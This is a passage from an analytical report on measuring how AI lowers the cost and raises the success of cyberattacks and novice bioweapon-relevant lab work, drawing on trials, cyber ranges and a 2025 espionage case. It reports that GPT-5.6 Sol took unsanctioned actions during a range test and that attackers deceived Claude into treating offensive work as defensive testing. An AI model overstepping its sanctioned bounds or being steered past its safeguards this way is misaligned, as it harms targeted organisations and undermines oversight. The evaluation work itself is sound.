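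The 10 per cent rule depends on how the analyst divides the attack. A stage that takes 12 per cent of the cost is a bottleneck, but it would no longer count as one if the analyst split it into two equal stages. Bottlenecks can also change as AI lowers costs. If AI cuts the costs of A, B and C by 90 per cent, the attack costs $23,500, and D's share rises from 10 to 43 per cent. Evaluators who keep testing only the skills behind the old bottlenecks would then miss the largest one.

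### What counts as a cost

Days of work are a reasonable measure of cost when people do the work. IAPS, a think tank, notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that people can take days or weeks to write a sophisticated exploit, a program that uses a software flaw, and that researchers using older AI models have done it in hours. This comparison directly shows the labour saved, but the value of that saving depends on the attacker's wages. An attack that needs 100 days of work at $2,000 a day and $20,000 of equipment costs $220,000, of which equipment is 9 per cent. At $200 a day it costs $40,000, of which equipment is half. AI that makes labour cheaper also raises equipment's share of the cost, and may make equipment or money for bribes the main obstacle.

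Estimating the cost of work in dollars also assumes that the attacker can buy it. Google can hire a security expert, but an amateur with no criminal contacts may be unable to find one at any price. For the amateur, AI makes an impossible attack possible more than it cuts a cost from $200,000 to $20,000, and a percentage saving can't describe that change. The survey held skill constant at the level of a median Google expert, which made the estimates comparable but left out this kind of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how attackers differ in capability. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest recording how much expertise a person still needs when using the AI, but they report no results.

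When AI does the work, the attacker pays for computing instead of labour, including the computing used in failed attempts. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds, each success costs $1,000 on average. Some evaluators have begun to measure this. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had the highest success rate per token (a small piece of text, and the unit AI companies usually charge by) on a range of autonomous cyber tasks. A model with a lower rate may still cost less per success if its tokens are cheap enough.

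Failed attempts are riskier against a real company than in a test, because each one may alert the defenders or leave evidence for the police. Jürgenson and Willemson's profit calculation includes a penalty for this risk, but a count of working days does not. An AI that works quickly and carelessly could therefore lower the measured cost of an attack while raising the actual cost to the attacker.

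Some costs also depend on the number of victims. A tool that attackers can use repeatedly has a fixed cost, which they spread over all their targets:

cost per target = cost of the tool ÷ number of targets + cost of each use

Suppose a tool costs $200,000 to make and $1,000 to use against each target. The cost per target is $21,000 with ten targets and $1,200 with a thousand. If AI halves the cost of making the tool, the cost per target falls by 48 per cent with ten targets but only 8 per cent with a thousand. If AI halves the cost of each use, it falls by 2 per cent with ten targets and 42 per cent with a thousand. The 13 attacks include both narrowly targeted operations and software that spread to computers around the world, so an average share across them mixes two different kinds of saving. Testing whether an AI can repeat a task against many targets, as Rodriguez and colleagues propose,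 would help separate the two.

### Google's use of the framework since 2025

Google at first used the new challenges alongside three older sets, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of AI companies' safety tests. By November 2025, Google had retired the older sets because they added little. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also describes an extension of the cost survey. For each stage of more than ten attacks, Google estimated both the cost and the proportion of the work that AI could foreseeably automate. The formula for the total saving requires both numbers. For example, if AI automated half of a stage that accounts for 36 per cent of an attack's cost, it would save 18 per cent of the total, less the cost of running the AI. Google used the estimates to interpret its test results and to judge how well its safeguards would work, but the report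 does not include them.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models and 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut, which Google's experts thought made the task only slightly easier. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 200. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do something at all, but it gives little information about cost, which depends on how many attempts fail.

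Google had expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it had also commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate complete multi-stage attacks and cover all seven attack types in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them. Google took this as confirmation that the model had not reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, although it had passed the lower threshold that triggers closer attention.

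The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not replace a human attacker in attacks like these, but weaker evidence about how much it could reduce an attacker's costs. In the invented attack, an AI that completed stages A to D but always failed at E would score zero, yet it would save a skilled attacker up to 95 per cent of the cost. To measure that saving, Google would have to record which stages the model completed and how long a person would need to finish the rest.

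Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed only the lower threshold, according to a summary of its model card by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, still treats cyber threat models and the threshold assessment as separate topics.

In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, a representative of another company, which tests clients' defences with AI, also called for benchmarks that measure how much effort or money a long, sophisticated attack requires. He described public cyber benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025.

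### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) reasoned that AI could lower attackers' costs and so raise the risk of attacks. That is very likely true, but the size of the effect depends on who the attackers are. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $50,000:

| Attacker | Attacks at $100,000 each | Attacks at $50,000 each |
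|---|---|---|
| Group that always spends its full budget of $1 million | 10 | 20 |
| Gang that attacks wherever it expects a profit | 40 | 50 |
| Spy agency that wants one particular secret | 1 | 1 |
| Amateur with $20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The gang has 40 possible victims who would each yield more than $100,000 and ten more who would each yield between $50,000 and $100,000, so halving the cost raises its activity by a quarter. The same cut doubles another attacker's activity and leaves the other two unchanged. A further cut to $20,000 would bring in the amateur, and perhaps thousands of others with similar budgets, so a small saving can matter more than a large one if it makes the attack affordable to more people.

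To predict the number of extra attacks, an analyst would need to know how many potential attackers have each budget, what they could gain from each victim and what else limits them. Cheaper break-ins will not make a gang attack more often if it already has more break-ins than it can turn into money. Ransom payments give some idea of the gains from ransomware, but the gains from espionage and sabotage may have no market price.

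Google needs such an estimate because its cyber threshold refers to expected harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no figure for how much cheaper an attack would have to become for a model to reach that threshold. Two assessors could agree that a model halves the cost of a major attack but disagree about whether it has reached the threshold, because one expects the number of attacks to double and the other expects it to barely increase.

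## Laboratory trials with novices: single tasks and the whole workflow

Righetti and SaferAI largely used judgement to estimate how much AI helps at each step of an attack. A randomised trial can measure this help directly. If the steps form a workflow, it can also show whether gains on single steps improve performance on the whole workflow. The largest public trial of this kind in biology, run in the summer of 2025, found signs of a benefit on some single tasks but none on the whole workflow.

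### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used low-risk materials. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

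Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) form the core of the workflow, and the researchers had registered completion of all three as their main outcome in advance. The table combines their intervals with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
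|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to 28) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to 18) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to 13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (80 against 63 per cent) and significant. However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence. They concluded that the AI of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures, though it seemed to help a little.

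The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. These 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. An AND node requires every step to be completed, so partial progress does not satisfy it. But the trial stopped after eight weeks, and some of the people who got partway might have finished with more time.

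Most experts had expected a larger effect. Parry and colleagues asked 77 people, before they learned the results, to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The median predictions were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while the superforecasters' medians were 8 and 16 per cent. These groups of respondents were small, so their ranking by accuracy is uncertain. Still, the overestimate of novices' ability without AI matters for any model whose baseline comes from specialists.

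### Four successes against five

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. With two more successes, the AI group's success rate would have been 18 per cent higher than the internet group's instead of 21 per cent lower. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

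The researchers had planned for far more successes, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Any trial of a long chain has this problem, because each added step reduces the number of people who finish, and the finishers provide most of the information about the whole chain.

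The result is more informative in percentage points. The upper end of the interval for the difference is 7 points, below the 10-point gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in the GovAI scenario. The comparison is only rough because that scenario involved different tasks and a longer period.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks, assuming that AI's effects on them are related. This gave a 1.32-fold increase for the core workflow, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and a 1.42-fold increase for a typical single task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes better use of the data than comparing four successes with five, but they chose this analysis after the trial, and its result depends on how alike the tasks are.

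### Tasks that succeed or fail together

If success on each of the three core tasks were independent, 1.2 per cent of the internet group and 2.0 per cent of the AI group would be expected to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Nine participants in the whole trial completed all three tasks, compared with the two or three expected.

Part of the gap comes from the trial's rules. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the success rate for virus production already counts those who failed at cell culture as failures. Multiplying all three rates therefore counts cell culture twice. This also inflates the estimate of how much AI raises the chance of completing the workflow, from 30 per cent to 62 per cent.

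Molecular cloning had no such link to the other two tasks, so it offers a better test of independence. The published tables don't list how many people completed each pair of tasks. But everyone who completed virus production must also have completed cell culture, so the nine people who completed all three tasks are exactly those who completed both virus production and cloning. Nine of the 23 people who completed virus production (39 per cent) also completed cloning, compared with 17 of the other 130 (13 per cent). If the two tasks were unrelated, about four people would be expected to complete both, and nine or more would do so in fewer than one in 200 such trials.

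People who left early or missed many sessions count as failing every task they had not finished, which makes results on different tasks somewhat correlated. Leaving these people out raises the expected number only from 3.8 to 4.4, so they explain little of the correlation. More likely, some participants were better at this work than others. Statistical models that gave each participant a general level of skill predicted the results far better than models that used only the task and the group. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at cell culture.

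The researchers had partly expected this when planning the trial. They assumed a correlation of 0.4 between cell culture and virus production, which raised their projected success rate without AI from 13 to 19 per cent, but treated cloning as independent of both.

The trial's rules also make it possible to work out the conditional rate at each step:

| Step | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
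|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Virus production, among those who completed cell culture | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 1.23 |
| Molecular cloning, among those who completed both | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0.51 |
| All three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

The AI group no longer leads at cloning, where the comparison includes 23 people. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in this direction about one time in five. Another possible explanation is that AI helped some less able people complete the first two tasks, and they then failed at cloning. Righetti's model includes a similar assumption about people who succeed in the laboratory with AI's help.

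This shows a difficulty in filling in a chain from trial data. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so the first and last rows compare similar groups. The middle rows compare only people who have already passed a step, and AI may have changed which people pass. To measure AI's effect on a later step fairly, researchers would have to randomise again among people who had reached it.

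### Where the AI group went wrong at cloning

The low success rate at cloning seems to reflect the use of wrong materials as well as a lack of hands-on skill. It first looked like a lack of skill because Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked participants' notebooks and conversations with AI and found that many of the 56 had ordered several extra materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method.

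The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41 per cent (12 out of 29), not 21 per cent (12 out of 56). Many of the failures came from the choice of materials, which people could make entirely on a computer and on which the AI models often gave bad advice. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed cloning instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

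The trial thus scored a short series of steps as one task, and AI failed at one step while people failed at another. This matters for forecasting because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can make up for poor manual skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. They also found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

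A lack of hands-on skill still limited many people. Seventeen of the 29 who chose correctly still failed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on inexperience as a defence because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their view some support, since more than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher. But few people in either group managed the other two core tasks.

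### Computer tasks and written plans

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to more than 17 per cent. This is about a 3.4-fold increase; the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one coding exercise, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The only exception was a long-form virology test, where novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

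Earlier studies mostly tested written plans. In a RAND exercise published in January 2024, people planned biological attacks on paper, and access to a language model made no significant difference. The exercise used 2023 models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial on people by July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

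Anthropic ran two further trials for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. In one, participants tried to write a virology protocol. They averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on catastrophic scenarios, assessors judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by AI.

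An error count is hard to turn into a probability for a leaf. If a single critical error ruins a protocol, the protocol is an AND node, and cutting the average from 6.6 errors to 4.3 helps only if some protocols reach zero. If errors occur independently, an average of 6.6 leaves about 1 protocol in 735 without a critical error, and an average of 4.3 leaves about 1 in 74. The chance of a usable protocol would have risen tenfold, but a small trial would probably still have found none. If errors instead cluster in the work of weaker participants, the change could be much smaller, and the average alone doesn't show which case applies.

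Written plans, computer tasks and bench work measure different leaves of an attack tree. A plan shows whether someone knows what to do, while a bench trial shows whether they can do it. Suppose a novice has a 10 per cent chance of writing a sound plan and a 5 per cent chance of carrying one out. The overall chance is then 0.5 per cent. If an AI makes every plan sound but doesn't help carry it out, the overall chance rises to 5 per cent. A study of plans alone would find near-perfect performance, and a study of people following a supplied plan would find no uplift.

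Analysts can't simply multiply the results of different studies either. Participants in the 2025 trial had to find their own procedures and choose their own materials, so their success rates already reflect AI's help with planning and analysis. Multiplying the 3.4-fold gain on computer tasks by the 1.4-fold gain at the bench would count some of that help twice.

AI models working alone show a similar gap between single tasks and the whole workflow. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), the leading models could handle many of the individual steps in designing a cloning experiment but did not reliably combine them into a complete design. Of 142 submissions that passed an automatic check of the result, 34 failed a review of the whole plan. The failed plans typically read well, and only someone who already knew the subject, not a novice, would notice the mistake.

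### AI agents with biological tools

All these trials gave people a chatbot or tested a model by itself. Biologists also use specialised AI tools, such as those that design or analyse biological molecules, and an AI agent can operate these tools for someone who doesn't know how. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warns that combining agents with these tools may create capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone.

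An invented step shows why separate tests would miss this. The step succeeds only if the software is good enough and someone runs it correctly. A novice runs the software correctly 10 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent with an agent's help. Ordinary software is good enough 10 per cent of the time, and a specialised tool 80 per cent:

| What the novice has | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
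| Agent only | 7% |
| Specialised tool only | 8% |
| Both | 56% |

The agent alone adds 6 percentage points and the tool alone adds 7. An analyst who adds these gains to the baseline expects 14 per cent with both, a quarter of the true figure. Splitting the leaf into two, software and operator, would give the right answer here, but only if the analyst already knows how the two depend on each other. If the agent uses the tool in ways that no evaluator thought of, or builds a new one, no combination of the separate results will give the right figure.

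The Frontier Model Forum based its concerns largely on conversations with experts, and its brief does not estimate how large the risks are. The brief cites a RAND test from June 2026 in which AI agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. It recommends that evaluators test agents and tools together. An attack tree would then use one estimate for the combination instead of calculating it from separate estimates for the agent and the tools.

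Laboratory robots could have a similar effect on hands-on work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote programs for a laboratory robot, and all three experiments that used them produced the intended DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation, probably because the researchers kept returning error messages to the model until the program ran. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments, while people designed the experiments and operated the bench. A lack of manual skill held back the novices of 2025. Someone with such equipment would need less of that skill, but they would have to get the equipment and keep it working.

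### How far the 2025 results still apply

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, as METR (2026) notes in a post on lessons from it. Participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Developers have since released several more generations. The upper limit of 2.6 for AI's effect on a typical task therefore can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

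The internet group's results should stay useful for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and the 6.6 per cent figure gives later trials and models a baseline, at least for these tasks. It is not the chance that a novice could make a virus alone, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately instead of passing the product of one to the next.

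Developers' judgements of their models' capabilities have gone further than the laboratory evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 system card treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not as able to substitute for rare experts. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version for general use has strong biology safeguards, and only approved organisations can use the version without them. The 2025 trial switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do.

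After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. The 2026 figure now looks low. Better advice on choosing materials could alone have raised the success rate at cloning, the task on which the AI group lost its lead. But nobody knows how many of those extra successes would come from people who could also complete the other tasks, and only those would raise the completion rate for the whole workflow.

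METR proposes running a large trial every six months and using benchmarks between trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so including another AI model in a trial adds little to the cost. Trials with experts would be harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define. METR also advises developers to have safeguards ready before a trial finds large uplift, since building them takes months.

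## Cyber ranges: finishing steps and finishing the attack

Only nine of the 153 novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed all three core tasks, so the trial provided little evidence about what it takes to finish. Cyber evaluators can gather such evidence more easily because they can repeat the same attack without recruiting participants. They test an AI agent, a model that runs commands on a computer and uses the results to choose its next action. The agent must complete a long sequence of steps on a simulated network called a cyber range. Evaluators can record how far it gets and whether it finishes.

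### Thirty-two steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven language models on two of its own ranges for a study published in March 2026, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has to find weaknesses that the institute planted. The other range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

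No model finished either range until April 2026, when the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported three complete attacks on The Last Ones in ten attempts. The table adds the previous best model and some later ones:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
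| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 1 of 10 |

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI reported the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists two completions for GPT-5.5 instead of three. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model finished once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and its developer later let anyone download it.

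Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model completes the attack in three of ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. A model that completes none of the ten could still have a true rate of up to 31 per cent.

### Average progress and complete attacks

In a simple chain, every step has the same chance of success and a run ends at the first failure, so the average number of steps completed determines the chance of finishing. An average of 16 steps implies a 95 per cent chance of success at each step and a 22 per cent chance of finishing. An average of 22 steps implies nearly 98 per cent at each step and a 46 per cent chance of finishing. The actual completion rates in the table were lower, at 0 and 30 per cent, but ten runs per model are too few to rule out the simple chain.

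The places where agents stop are better evidence against it, because a few hard steps seem to stop most runs. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

An invented range shows what hard steps do to the two measures. It has 32 steps, and agents always pass all of them except the 12th and the 28th:

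| Agent | Chance of passing step 12 | Chance of passing step 28 | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0% | 12.6 | 0% |
| Second | 90% | 0% | 25.4 | 0% |
| Third | 90% | 60% | 28.1 | 54% |

The second agent completes twice as many steps on average as the first, but neither has any chance of finishing the attack. The third agent averages fewer than three steps more than the second, yet it finishes more than half the time. Average progress is therefore a poor predictor of when agents will start completing attacks.

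The result on The Last Ones was similar. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. The three complete runs therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain in average steps over Opus 4.6.

An agent that stops at step 27 may already have reached valuable data, so the evaluator also needs to know what an attacker could do at each stage.

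### Larger budgets and second tries

A chain usually gives each step one probability, as if the attacker tried it once, but agents on a range can try again after a failure. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each try at a step independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent with one try at each step finishes about one run in 4 billion. With up to five tries at each step, it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and with up to ten, 97 per cent. An expert who assumes a single try at each step could therefore underestimate a persistent agent's chance of finishing by a factor of a billion.

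The number on each leaf should be the chance that the agent passes the step within its token budget, and a larger budget raises that chance at every step. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no complete attacks. Newer models also make better use of large budgets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the institute's chart of progress on The Last Ones, where older models such as GPT-4o level off early while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens.

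The effect also appears on single tasks. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

These budgets are cheap for an attacker. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker can also retry the whole attack. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one complete attack.

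Attempts are probably not independent here either. New attempts do not help an agent that cannot pass a particular step, but they can help more than the calculation suggests if they build on progress from an earlier attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on another model's progress. Longer attempts also become wasteful eventually, because some agents keep working after a mistake they cannot recover from. The institute found that the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again.

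### One ability behind many steps

AI developers usually improve a model as a whole, which helps with many steps at once. If a new model raises the chance of success at each of 32 steps from 95 to 98 per cent, the chance of finishing the attack rises from 19 to 52 per cent. If an analyst counted that three-point gain at only one step, the estimate for the whole attack would rise from 19 to only 20 per cent.

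The newer version of Mythos Preview is a possible example. It finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first version did, and it also finished a second range, which no model had finished before. The samples are small, but improvement on two different ranges is consistent with a general gain in ability.

A long attack also requires a model to put steps in sequence and recover from errors, which tests of single steps do not measure. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, uses attack trees to organise its scenarios and explains that models often do well on individual tasks but fail at this sequencing or recovery. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 of the company's medium and hard single tasks at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios. If an agent loses track of its plan, multiplying its success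 rates on separate tasks will overstate its chance of finishing.

An attack tree has no obvious leaf for keeping track of a plan, since the agent needs that ability throughout. The AI Security Institute points out that an agent's progress on a range does not show whether it stalled because one step was too hard or because it could not sustain a long operation. Starting some runs partway through would help distinguish these causes. If an agent passes step 20 when it starts there, but not after working through the first 19 steps, it probably has the skill but has lost track of the plan.

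### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones has a route that its designers chose, so its steps were known in advance. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December. The times and costs in the table come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

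| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had finished The Last Ones in most of its attempts but never finished Zero Energy. The next models in the table finished Zero Energy every time. Completion rates on Zero Energy did not indicate that this jump was coming, because they were zero until it happened.

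Once a model finishes every run, its completion rate can't improve, so measuring an attack's cost, as Google DeepMind does, becomes more informative than measuring its chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra's advantage over GPT-6 Astra, for example, appears only in time and money, with a median cost about 60 per cent lower.

The range also shows how hard it is to list every route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute followed standard defensive practices, including threat modelling and an expert review. A configuration mistake still gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. The planners had missed a branch, as the students and mechanics did with the car that would not start. Because of the mistake, the results are better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one, and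 the institute plans to test the two separately.

Designers of real systems miss branches too. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described an exercise on its own research platform in which a model found an attack with five linked steps for less than £150. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Agents may also act outside the network that the evaluators set up. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in an earlier test by the institute while looking for a way into the range. After reporting an incident of this kind in August, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The agents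 on Zero Energy had no internet access.

### Defenders who respond

In April, the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has automated protection software, but no human or AI responds to alarms. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

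The absence of defenders matters most for an agent that relies on repeated tries. In the example of 32 steps with a 50 per cent chance of success per try, an agent that can retry without limit always finishes eventually if there are no defenders. If each try also has a 2 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then end the attack, the agent finishes only 28 per cent of the time. The completion rate of an agent that needs fewer tries would fall much less. Two agents with the same completion rate on an undefended range could pose quite different risks to a company with a good security team.

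Other evaluators have added some defences. The open test *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes protective software on individual machines, and the models tested got past some of it. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a defended network and scored them from the network's own logs. Only Claude Mythos reached the end, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the headline indicates, the ranking no longer held once the models had inexpensive supporting software. A success rate therefore depends on the model's tools as well as the model, and an attacker may have better tools than the evaluator. Neither test shows how agents would fare against a team that changes its defences during the attack.

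### The 2025 espionage campaign

Reported attacks are a useful check on the ranges because real targets have defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude models against organisations around the world. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic as saying that the AI obtained access to confirmed high-value targets.

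The group's human operators still directed the campaign, assigning tasks from researching targets to removing data. They also deceived Claude into treating the work as defensive testing for a security firm. The ranges leave out both jobs, because evaluators supply the goal and turn off the safeguards.

The report's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The law firm Paul, Weiss applies it to the whole operation, but the wording quoted in *GTG-1002* refers to "tactical operations", which may leave out planning and the choice of targets. The meaning of the percentage also depends on what Anthropic counted. If it counted individual actions, a fast agent could account for 90 per cent of them while replacing a much smaller share of the hours people would have worked.

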